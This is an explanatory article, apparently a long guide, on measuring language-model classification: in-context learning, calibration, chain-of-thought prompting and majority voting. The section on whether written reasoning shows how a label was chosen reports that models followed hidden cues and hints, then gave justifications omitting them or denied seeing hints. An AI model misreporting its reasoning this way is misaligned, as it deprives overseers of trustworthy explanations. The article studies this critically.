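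Later training can make models less likely to follow swapped labels. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models, scored against the ordinary labels, fell as low as 31%. Flan-PaLM, the same models after fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, never fell clearly below guessing. But Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". So a model that keeps to the ordinary meaning of "positive" after 32 examples with swapped labels may still be able to learn from examples. Developers now train nearly all chat models to follow instructions, so a swapped-label test could underestimate this ability in them.

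### Recognising a task and learning one

Two abilities are at work in these experiments. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, a different team from the one that tested models on fallacies, called them task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the demonstrations remind the model of a task it already knows, such as judging whether a review is favourable. In task learning, the model picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. If only recognition is at work, then

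p(label | item, pairs) = p(label | item, inputs, labels)

On the right-hand side, the model has the demonstrated inputs and labels but no information about which label belongs to which input, and that information would add nothing.

Pan and colleagues used three kinds of demonstration to separate recognition from learning. With correct labels, a model can use both abilities, while random labels let it use only recognition. Arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1 in place of "negative" and "positive", let it use only learning, provided the prompt also omits the instruction. The researchers reassigned the symbols for every prompt because the models had learned in training to associate even "0" with "negative".

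An invented example shows why all three are needed. Three models classify film reviews as positive or negative, and guessing would score 50.

| Model | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Random labels | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 82 | 80 | 51 |
| B | 60 | 82 | 62 | 81 |
| C | 60 | 82 | 80 | 81 |

All three models gain 22 points from correct demonstrations, so an ordinary few-shot test can't distinguish them. Model A only recognises the task, so it does just as well with random labels but fails when the labels are meaningless symbols. Model B learns from the pairs, and random labels make it less accurate. Model C learns a rule from the demonstrations when there is one and otherwise relies on its training. A and C have the same ground-truth label effect ratio, 0.09, and only the test with meaningless symbols shows that C can learn.

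In the actual experiment, Pan and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, scores were about the same at every model size and with any number of demonstrations. Even GPT-3's smallest version, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With symbols, small models did poorly regardless of the number of demonstrations, but large ones improved as the number grew. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models scored well above their random-label results. Small models in 2023 therefore resembled model A, and the largest were closer to model C.

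The improvement was slower on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) than on sentiment. The symbols may be easier to learn when they stand for a distinction the model already makes. Pan and colleagues accept that this could count as an advanced form of recognition, in which the model works out that 1 means "positive" and then applies its existing idea of a positive review. A stricter test would use symbols for an unfamiliar distinction, such as the PLOVER rule that separates announcing a hunger strike from holding one.

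A single few-shot score mixes recognition and learning in unknown proportions, and training may also improve one at the expense of the other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities competed during pre-training, and that models in which they competed more strongly did worse with demonstrations.

### Label frequency, recency and order

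Demonstrations can also push a model towards a label regardless of the item. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described two such biases in GPT-3 and similar models. The models favoured the label that appears most often in the demonstrations (majority label bias) and labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias). The paper also described a bias that does not depend on the demonstrations, common token bias, in which models favour words that are frequent in the training data, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia".

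The few-shot prompt for the train sentence has two demonstrations of each label, so it should not trigger majority label bias. But its last demonstration is labelled "sarcastic", which is also the correct answer for the test item. A model with a strong recency bias would get this item right without analysing it. Across a whole test set, the same bias would raise the score for sarcastic items and lower it for the others.

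Four demonstrations can appear in 24 different orders. Yao Lu and colleagues showed in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2022) that changing the order alone could move a model from near the best results of the time to near random guessing. An order that suited one model did not reliably suit another. Comparing two models with one fixed order may therefore favour one of them by accident.

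Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The tester replaces the item with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. Since "N/A" is neither sarcastic nor sincere, any preference must come from the prompt or from the model's training. The tester then divides it out:

corrected score of label y = p(y | demonstrations, item) / p(y | demonstrations, "N/A")

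and picks the label with the highest corrected score. Suppose the model gives "sarcastic" a probability of 0.7 for "N/A" and 0.6 for a real item. The corrected scores are 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "sarcastic" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "not sarcastic", so the answer changes. The model was leaning towards "sarcastic" before it had any item to judge, and the item moved it the other way.

Calibration generally raised accuracy when Yoo and colleagues applied it to GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, and it made both models less sensitive to wrong labels. Some of the harm from wrong labels may therefore have come from such biases. The method needs the label probabilities, so a tester who sees only the model's text output cannot use it. "N/A" may also be a poor stand-in for a neutral item. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes one later variant that uses random words from the task's own texts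 instead and another that estimates the bias from a batch of real items.

### How the tester chose the demonstrations

Because the choice and order of demonstrations matter so much, testers often try several versions and keep the best. Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho objected to this in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). If a tester compares 50 four-example prompts on 1,000 labelled items and reports the winner, someone with only four labelled examples could not have identified that prompt as the best. Perez and colleagues also tried choosing prompts using only the few available examples, for instance by cross-validation, which holds back each example in turn and tests on it. The chosen prompts were barely better than random picks and much worse than prompts chosen with a large labelled set.

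The objection applies to the paper that popularized the term, because Brown and colleagues tuned the number of demonstrations on development sets. Their test items were still separate, so the scores were valid estimates for those prompts, but they understated how much labelled data it takes to find such a prompt.

Choosing demonstrations by their scores on the test items is worse, because it also inflates the winning set's score, as with the fallacy prompts. Suppose 20 sets of demonstrations each have a true accuracy of 75%, and the tester tries each on 200 items. If their errors were independent, the best set would score about 81% on average. In practice, different prompts often fail on the same items, which makes the inflation smaller.

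In *Conventional Commit Classification using Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering*, Al Hasan, Quadir and Tawhid (2026) had open models sort 3,200 code changes to a database program into types such as bug fix and new feature. They present the method as a way to avoid needing labelled training data. But they picked clear and representative demonstrations from the dataset, chose the number and layout of examples by trial, and based some of the prompt's tie-breaking rules on patterns they had seen in the data. They don't mention using a separate set of code changes to make these decisions.

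A random draw of demonstrations avoids this selection, and repeating the draw shows how much the result depends on it. Min and colleagues used several draws for this reason, while Pan and colleagues drew a new set for every test item. The average over draws estimates how well few-shot prompting will work for a new user with the few examples they happen to have.

### What demonstrations add in recent classification studies

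The experiments with random, swapped and symbolic labels used models that are now several generations old, so their numbers are not a reliable guide to current ones. Recent studies seldom include such controls, but they show how much the gain from few-shot examples varies, and some publish enough detail to show where it came from.

von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?*, asked three models to sort 5,072 answers from a German survey into 22 reasons for taking part, such as interest, money or a wish to help science. The few-shot prompt added one example per category. Macro-F1 rose by 0.18 for both Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, and Mistral NeMo, while GPT-4o stayed at about 0.7. A gain of 0.18 looks like strong adaptation, but the zero-shot prompt often failed to produce exactly one category, and the researchers counted those outputs as wrong.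 Their tables of predicted and reference labels make it possible to work out the accuracy with and without these outputs.

| Model | Accuracy, zero-shot to few-shot | Outputs without exactly one category | Accuracy on the remaining outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 55.3 to 74.0 | 821 to 161 | 65.9 to 76.4 |
| Mistral NeMo | 60.3 to 77.4 | 800 to 51 | 71.5 to 78.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.7 to 79.7 | 220 to 287 | 84.4 to 84.5 |

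Mistral NeMo's gain of 17 points shrinks to 7 when only usable outputs are counted. The comparison is rough, because the usable outputs under the two prompts cover different survey answers. Still, much of the improvement seems to be in format. Of the model's 800 unusable zero-shot outputs, 493 were for answers that the human coders had filed under "incentive", one of the easiest categories. With demonstrations, only five such outputs remained. Written descriptions of the categories, without examples, had already raised the model's accuracy to 74%.

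The 22 demonstrations also came from the survey answers that the models had to classify, and they stayed in the test data. They make up under half a percent of the items, but many people answer such a question in a word or two, so a demonstration may exactly match other test items.

GPT-4o could still improve despite its flat score. After fine-tuning on 4,048 labelled answers, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.87 on the remaining 1,024. The largest improvements were in the catch-all categories, such as "No reason", which covers replies like "don't know" and "???". GPT-4o identified 134 of 359 such answers with the zero-shot prompt, only 50 with demonstrations, and 63 of 72 after fine-tuning. One example per category was apparently not enough to show how the coders treated empty replies.

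Demonstrations can also lower a score. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* tested five Llama models on sentences about eight disputed topics, such as nuclear energy and school uniforms. The models had to classify each sentence as an argument for a position, an argument against it, or no argument. The few-shot prompt added one example of each class.

| Model | No demonstrations | Three demonstrations |
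|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1 | 73.9 |

With about 1,600 sentences in all, the losses of the two largest models could be due to chance, but the 8-billion-parameter model's loss of 10 points could not. The researchers suspect that the three example sentences were not representative of such varied arguments. Label frequency may also be a cause, because over half the sentences in the full dataset are not arguments, whereas the labels are equally common in the examples. Whatever the explanation, the 10-point loss shows that these examples misled the model, since its ability to adapt can't be less than zero.

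The study of code changes has the largest gain, but also the least convincing. Al Hasan and colleagues report that demonstrations raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 33.6% to 61.5%, with a precision of 0.382 and an F1 score of 0.471. These scores are suspiciously close to those of a model that gave every item the same label in a test set where 61.5% of items had that label, which would have a weighted precision of 0.379 and a weighted F1 of 0.469. Such a test set would not fit the researchers' description of their dataset as approximately balanced. Without the counts for each label, the 28-point gain is poor evidence that the model learned to tell the types of change apart. LLaMA-3-8B gained only one point on the same data.

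Models sometimes copy an answer from the demonstrations. Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026), in *CME-SpectrumBench*, saw this in preliminary tests of whether models can read numerical values off physics data when given three solved examples. They made sure that no correct answer matched the answer to an earlier example, so that copying could not earn points. This safeguard is not normally available in classification, because the correct label usually appears in the demonstrations. With two equally common labels, a model that copied a label at random would be right half the time.

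### Demonstrations and reasoning models

Some developers of reasoning models have advised against demonstrations. In the January 2025 paper that introduced DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that few-shot prompting consistently worsened the model's performance. It listed this among the model's limitations, without figures, and recommended describing the problem and the output format directly, with no examples. OpenAI gave milder advice in its guide to its early reasoning models, suggesting that users start without examples and add some if the output had complicated requirements. It also warned that examples that did not quite match the instructions could do harm.

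There is little evidence from classification. Al Hasan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output, and its accuracy rose slightly with demonstrations, from 56.5% to 57.5%, whereas DeepSeek had described a loss. Demonstrations might lower accuracy because these models are trained mainly on questions without solved examples, so few-shot prompts differ from most of their training prompts. Examples that give only a label may also lead the model to write less reasoning than it otherwise would.

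A reasoning model that gains nothing from demonstrations may still be able to learn from them. It may already know the task, the label names and the format, in which case demonstrations such as four labelled film reviews would give it no new information. A test of adaptation would need a rule that the model could not already know and could learn only from the demonstrations.

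## Chain-of-thought prompting and the claim that it measures reasoning

A chain-of-thought prompt makes the label depend on reasoning that the model has just written. The model could write many different chains, so the probability of a label is an average over all of them:

p(label | item) = Σ_z p(z | item) · p(label | item, z)

where z is one possible chain of thought. Suppose that in 80% of its chains about the train sentence, a model notices that "lovely" clashes with the late train, and then answers "sarcastic" 95% of the time. In the other 20% it takes "lovely" at face value and answers "sarcastic" only 10% of the time. Overall it answers "sarcastic" in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 78% of runs. A single run follows only one chain, whereas self-consistency, the vote over several chains, approximates the average.

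Writing out its reasoning also gives a model more computation. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do little for a one-word answer. Each token of reasoning adds another pass through the network, and later passes can use the intermediate results already written.

Testers who treat a chain-of-thought score as a measure of reasoning may be relying on three separate claims: that having the model write out its reasoning raises accuracy, that a gain in accuracy shows the task needs reasoning, and that the written reasoning shows how the model reached its label. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

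### Where written reasoning raises accuracy

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave models eight demonstrations, each with a worked solution. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model rose from 17.9% with ordinary demonstrations to 56.9% with worked solutions. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and did worse than when they answered directly. Even large models gained little or nothing on single-step problems or on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

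Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the method helped. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra tokens but no content. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as ordinary few-shot prompting. The gain therefore seems to depend both on what the text contains and on whether it comes before the answer. The test with dots is the weaker of the two, because the model wrote only one dot for each character in the required equation, and a full chain is usually much longer.

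Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, introduced chain-of-thought prompting without demonstrations. With it, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA. One of their largest gains, from 12.7% to 54.8% on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, depended on how they asked for the final answer. With the plainer cue "The answer is", accuracy was 54.3% when the model answered directly and 52.3% when it reasoned first.

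*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path in a graph), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question text or the model's output.

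Even the small gain from chain-of-thought prompting outside mathematics and logic may overstate its advantage over direct answering. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for instance by combining direct answers to several prompts.

Their results also show that a task can require reasoning even when chain-of-thought prompting brings no gain. Several of their commonsense and reading-comprehension datasets call for inference, yet writing it out made almost no difference. When testers apply the method to classification, what matters is whether a gain means the task requires reasoning.

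### Nine models on five classification tasks

Guo and colleagues designed TextReasoningBench to test whether reasoning helps with text classification. Besides SST-2 and iSarcasmEval, it includes AG News (news topics), TREC-QC (the type of answer a question calls for) and SemEval-2018 (irony in tweets). They tested four small models (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) and five large ones (GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2).

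In the main experiment, Guo and colleagues used no demonstrations and planned five runs of every combination. All methods used the same instruction, and the chain-of-thought prompt added "Let's think step by step". A model could write up to 512 tokens per call, or 2,048 with Long-CoT, a method that asks for much longer reasoning.

The table gives the macro-F1 of GPT-5.2 and the small models, first with direct answering and then with chain-of-thought prompting.

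| Model | AG News | TREC-QC | SST-2 | SemEval-2018 | iSarcasmEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.9 to 86.7 | 92.6 to 92.3 | 95.3 to 95.3 | 85.9 to 86.0 | 75.0 to 75.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8 to 86.7 | 85.4 to 84.0 | 92.8 to 93.3 | 66.7 to 65.9 | 51.7 to 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 to 83.9 | 81.8 to 76.0 | 92.9 to 90.6 | 44.0 to 66.1 | 32.0 to 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.9 to 81.5 | 82.9 to 71.5 | 91.2 to 90.9 | 70.2 to 62.0 | 62.1 to 52.2 |
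| Gemma-3-4B | 74.3 to 77.9 | 67.4 to 61.5 | 91.0 to 91.1 | 40.4 to 60.1 | 28.6 to 47.3 |

Guo and colleagues describe the gains from ordinary chains of thought as limited but consistent, which overstates their consistency. Across all nine models, macro-F1 rose in 26 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset and fell in 19. Among the large models alone, it rose in 15 of 25.

Chain-of-thought prompting roughly doubled the number of tokens for GPT-5.2 and changed its average macro-F1 from 87.3 to 87.1. Long-CoT raised the average to 89.0, with the largest gain on iSarcasmEval, where the score reached 79.4. Long-CoT also had four times the token limit, so its advantage could come from longer reasoning or from fewer chains being cut short.

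More elaborate methods had more extreme effects. Tree-of-thought prompting, in which the model explores several branches of reasoning and can backtrack, reduced GPT-4o-mini's score on AG News from 82.8 to 48.0 but raised Qwen3-8B's on iSarcasmEval from 32.0 to 67.7. For GPT-5.2, three methods, including tree-of-thought, have a reported standard deviation of zero on all five datasets. Five sampled runs at temperature 0.9 would hardly ever produce identical scores on every dataset, so these scores may come from single runs.

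Sorting news by topic probably doesn't require reasoning, even though all four small models gained from it on AG News. Qwen3-8B scored 78.3 with direct answering, 83.9 with reasoning, 86.0 with four demonstrations and no reasoning, and 85.0 with both. The demonstrations helped more than the chain of thought, so the model probably lacked information about the boundaries between the dataset's categories, and reasoning partly made up for that.

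Reasoning can also lead a model away from a dataset's labeling rules. In TREC-QC, the correct label for "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" is "Human". Guo and colleagues describe one error in which a model chose that label when it answered directly but switched to "Description" after reasoning. The second answer is defensible because the question asks for a description of someone, but it is wrong under the dataset's rules. All four small models scored lower on TREC-QC with reasoning.

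### Better judgement or a different threshold

On iSarcasmEval, chain-of-thought prompting lowered Llama's macro-F1 by 10 points and raised Gemma's by 19. Reasoning might have harmed Llama's judgement and improved Gemma's. It might also have changed how readily each model answers "sarcastic".

Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It treats a classifier as an observer who answers "sarcastic" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

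d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of sarcastic items that the model labels "sarcastic", and F is the share of other items that it labels the same way. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes the two classes. The criterion, c, is the model's threshold for answering "sarcastic", and a higher c means that the model needs more evidence to give that answer.

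An invented test set of 200 sarcastic tweets and 1,200 others shows how much the threshold alone can do.

| Threshold | Sarcastic tweets labelled "sarcastic" / "not sarcastic" | Other tweets labelled "sarcastic" / "not sarcastic" | d′ | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 / 100 | 106 / 1,094 | 1.35 | 70.3 |
| Lenient | 190 / 10 | 739 / 461 | 1.35 | 44.4 |

The model separates the classes equally well in both rows, but its macro-F1 differs by 26 points. If a chain-of-thought prompt moved it from the strict threshold to the lenient one, a tester might conclude that reasoning had made it much worse at recognizing sarcasm.

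Guo and colleagues published no tables of this kind, but their scores allow a rough reconstruction. Accuracy gives the number of correct labels, and macro-F1 then determines how they divide between the classes. The calculation assumes that 200 of the 1,400 tweets are sarcastic, as in the original English test set, and that the parser could read every reply. The last column is the average of the model's accuracy on sarcastic tweets and its accuracy on the others. Random guessing scores 50 on this measure, however often the guess is "sarcastic".

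| Model and regime | Sarcastic tweets found, of 200 | False alarms, of 1,200 | Share of all tweets labelled "sarcastic" | Macro-F1 | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 97 | 212 | 22% | 62.1 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chain of thought | 192 | 606 | 57% | 52.2 | 73 |
| Gemma-3-4B, direct | 195 | 995 | 85% | 28.6 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-4B, chain of thought | 189 | 687 | 63% | 47.3 | 69 |

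With reasoning, Llama found almost twice as many sarcastic tweets, but its false alarms nearly tripled. Macro-F1 fell because false alarms lower it sharply when six tweets in seven are not sarcastic. Yet average recall rose by about 7 points, and d′ rose from about 0.9 to 1.7. Llama apparently became better at telling the classes apart, but its threshold for calling a tweet sarcastic dropped so far that macro-F1 fell.

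Gemma's threshold moved the other way. When Gemma answered directly, it labelled almost every tweet "sarcastic", and reasoning removed about 300 false alarms. Average recall rose here too, although d′ is hard to estimate when a model correctly labels nearly every sarcastic tweet.

The opposite changes in macro-F1 therefore mostly reflect the models' different starting points. On iSarcasmEval, the four small models scored between 29 and 62 with direct answering and between 47 and 53 with a chain of thought. A tester who published only macro-F1 would report that reasoning harmed Llama, even though the reconstruction suggests that reasoning improved its ability to detect sarcasm.

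A model's threshold can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI. Telling them that 80% of the texts came from AI, instead of 20%, moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI", and left sensitivity roughly the same.

A request to think step by step may have a similar effect if it leads the model to search for hidden meaning. *SarcasmMiner* (2026) describes a model that was trained to reason about sarcasm in audio and video and had a false-positive rate of 0.45. It often invented conflicts between what speakers said and what they meant. When a speaker was delighted about a trip to the International Space Station, the model's reasoning cited "exaggerated, almost theatrical enthusiasm".

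In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) interrupted a model's reasoning after each token and measured the probability of each label. For one harmless text, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. The average probability of the wrong label also rose steadily across other false alarms. Some rise was inevitable because they selected cases that ended with the wrong label, but its probability finished close to 100%.

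This overconfidence matters when false alarms must be rare. Chegini and colleagues adjusted the threshold of a fine-tuned safety classifier so that it flagged at most 1% of harmless texts. It then caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. At the ordinary threshold, however, reasoning generally improved accuracy across their experiments, so whether it helps can depend on how many false alarms the user will accept.

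### Whether the text shows how the model chose its label

A chain of thought about the train sentence might cite "again" as a sign of a long-running grievance. Neither higher accuracy nor a sound argument is evidence that the word influenced the label. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led to correct answers in mathematics and found the logic correct in 48, but they left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'".

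In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption by adding features to the prompt that pushed the model towards a particular answer, such as demonstrations in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models often chose the wrong answer as a result and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the added features. Reasoning models can do the same. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models used a hint in the prompt but wrote that they saw no hints.

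An omission of this kind shows that the explanation is incomplete, but not that the written steps had no effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps. They stopped a model's reasoning after each step, had the model finish from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in that proportion:

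importance of a step = P(same answer after the step) − P(same answer before it)

In one geometry problem, the model checked for a mistake twice, in similar words. The first check changed nothing, but the second found a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to identify the important steps from the text alone. Important steps were rare, making up about 2% of all steps for the smallest model with its reasoning mode off. The best judge scored only a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges with special training reached about half of the possible score on chains that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% on chains that ended in a correct one. These figures come from small models solving mathematics problems, so they may not apply to large models or to classification.

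In a classification experiment by Du and colleagues, a small Qwen model judged whether the narrators of 100 personal stories had behaved badly. In every story, most readers had blamed the narrator. When Du and colleagues added a cue suggesting that the narrator was not at fault, the model's agreement with that view rose from 37% to 95%. The share of responses with at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer fell from 58% to 15%. In most of the cued responses, the answer was thus already settled, and no single step changed it much.

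A low score on this measure doesn't prove that a step is useless. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and always works out each part correctly. Writing down the value of one part doesn't change the probability of the final answer, because the model would have worked it out anyway, but the answer may still depend on that value. To test whether "again" influenced the label, a tester could delete the word from the train sentence and rerun the model.

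### When models reason without being asked

Measuring the gain from reasoning requires a score without reasoning, which is becoming hard to obtain. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on GSM8K, two of them general models and one, Mathstral-7B, trained for mathematical reasoning. Mathstral wrote out its steps even when given only the problem, so its "zero-shot" score was already a chain-of-thought score.

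| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with worked examples from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The phrase added about 2 points for Mathstral and Qwen but 14 for Llama. Llama sometimes gave an answer first and reasoned afterwards. In a problem about mixing drinks, it began with a wrong answer of 16 litres, worked out the correct figure of 15, and then returned to 16. Asking for steps first meant that its reasoning could affect the answer.

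Worked examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the loss to the effort of imitating an unfamiliar style and format. Their results support this, since Mathstral scored up to 83.6% when the examples were its own unprompted solutions. They also report a loss of at least 5 points for Qwen, but one of their results with worked examples is 87.6%, a loss of 1 point. The study covers a single mathematics benchmark and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about classification or today's leading models.

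In *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School found a similar pattern on difficult multiple-choice science questions, asking each question 25 times. Asking for step-by-step thinking modestly improved the average score of most models without built-in reasoning, but it also made their answers more variable, so they sometimes failed questions they would otherwise have got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took considerably longer to answer.

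Built-in reasoning can lower accuracy on simple tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compares models with their reasoning mode on and off, using tasks that involve individual characters. Reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B less accurate at deciding whether a string was a palindrome, and it made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on the character tasks.

Turning off the reasoning mode doesn't guarantee a direct answer, so it may not provide a clean baseline. With that mode off, the Qwen models that Du and colleagues tested still wrote dozens of steps per problem, and sometimes more than a hundred. Chegini and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply and then read off the probabilities of the labels, so the model couldn't write anything. This method requires control over how the reply begins and access to those probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. This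 format may also have been rare in a reasoning model's training, so a low score could reflect unfamiliarity with it.

Hidden reasoning may have affected the direct-answer scores in TextReasoningBench. Guo and colleagues do not state whether they turned it off, but we can calculate token counts from their published efficiency figure, which is macro-F1 divided by the number of tokens. On iSarcasmEval, Gemini-2.5-Flash used about 560 tokens per tweet in the direct condition, while Kimi-K2 used about 13. A bare label takes only a few tokens, so Gemini was probably producing hidden reasoning. That would help explain why the chain-of-thought prompt improved its macro-F1 on only one of the five datasets. The evidence is not conclusive, because the same calculation gives about 270 tokens for GPT-4o-mini, which has no hidden reasoning mode. If Gemini was reasoning in both conditions, the difference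 between its scores measures the effect of asking a model to reason when it already does.

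## What a majority vote does to accuracy

When a model reasons before answering, its label can depend on which chain of thought it happens to write. A majority vote over several runs reduces this randomness. Many testers also expect it to raise accuracy, since occasional mistakes should be outvoted. Whether mistakes are outvoted on a given item depends on how often a single run gets that item right.

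### Two labels

Suppose a model labels an item correctly with probability p in each run, and the tester sends the same prompt K times, where K is odd. Each run samples afresh, so for this one item the runs are independent. The vote is correct if more than half of the runs are:

V_K(p) = Σ C(K, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(K − j), summed over j from (K + 1)/2 to K

C(K, j) is the number of ways to pick which j of the K runs are correct. With three runs, the vote is correct if all three are, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives

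V_3(p) = 3p² − 2p³

If a model gets an item right 70% of the time, a majority vote over three answers raises its accuracy on that item to 78.4%. If it gets the item right 40% of the time, the vote lowers accuracy to 35.2%, and at exactly 50% accuracy stays the same. The Marquis de Condorcet published the same reasoning about juries in 1785.

More votes push further in the same direction. Two extra votes can change the result only if the leading label is ahead by one and both new votes go against it. Let M = (K + 1)/2 be the smallest possible majority. The correct label leads by one and then loses with probability C(K, M) · p^M · (1 − p)^(M+1). The wrong label leads by one and then loses with probability C(K, M) · p^(M+1) · (1 − p)^M. The difference is the net effect of the two votes:

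V_(K+2)(p) − V_K(p) = C(K, M) · [p(1 − p)]^M · (2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 sets the sign, so extra votes always help above 50% and always hurt below it.

A majority vote therefore amplifies any bias the model already has. Suppose a model labels each borderline tweet sarcastic in 60% of runs, whether or not the tweet is sarcastic. A vote over three runs raises that rate to 64.8%, and a vote over many runs brings it close to 100%. The model then finds more of the sarcastic tweets but also mislabels more of the others. On a dataset like iSarcasmEval, where few tweets are sarcastic, this could lower macro-F1.

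### Easy and hard items in one test

A test set usually contains some items that the model gets right more than half the time and others that it gets right less often. The table uses an invented test set in which the model gets half of the items right 90% of the time and the other half 40% of the time.

| Votes per item | Items at 90% | Items at 40% | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 40.0 | 65.0 |
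| 3 | 97.2 | 35.2 | 66.2 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 31.7 | 65.4 |
| 11 | 100.0 | 24.7 | 62.3 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Overall accuracy rises slightly as votes are added, then falls below its starting point. Accuracy on the easy items rises quickly and soon levels off near its maximum, while accuracy on the hard items keeps falling. The gains shrink much faster than the losses because p(1 − p), in the formula for two extra votes, is 0.09 for the easy items and 0.24 for the hard ones.

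Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this rise and fall in GPT-3.5's results on several multiple-choice datasets and explained it by such mixtures. For a test with two labels and two kinds of item, they derived the number of votes at which accuracy peaks:

K* = 2 · ln[ α/(1 − α) · (2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

where α is the share of easy items, p₁ is the single-run accuracy on them and p₂ is the accuracy on the hard ones. The invented test gives K* = 2.8, so three votes are best, as in the table.

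The average accuracy of single runs is not enough to predict whether majority voting will raise or lower accuracy. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) constructs five cases that all start at 75%, yet voting leaves one unchanged, quickly lowers another, and lowers a third before raising it above its starting point. Simpler cases, also averaging 75%, show how this can happen. If the model has a 75% chance of getting each item right, three votes give 84.4% accuracy, and adding more votes moves accuracy towards 100%. If the model always gets three quarters of the items right and always gets the rest wrong, voting changes nothing. If it always gets five eighths of the items right and gets each of the others right a third of the time, accuracy falls towards 62.5% as votes are added.

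Voting can also reverse the order of two models. A model that is always right on 80% of items and always wrong on the rest beats one that has a 75% chance of being right on each item. With three votes each, however, the second model leads by 84.4% to 80%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports a reversal of this kind in experiments on two classification tasks, QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same thing). A voted score, which some developers quote when they launch a model, is therefore no substitute for a single-run score.

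### More than two labels

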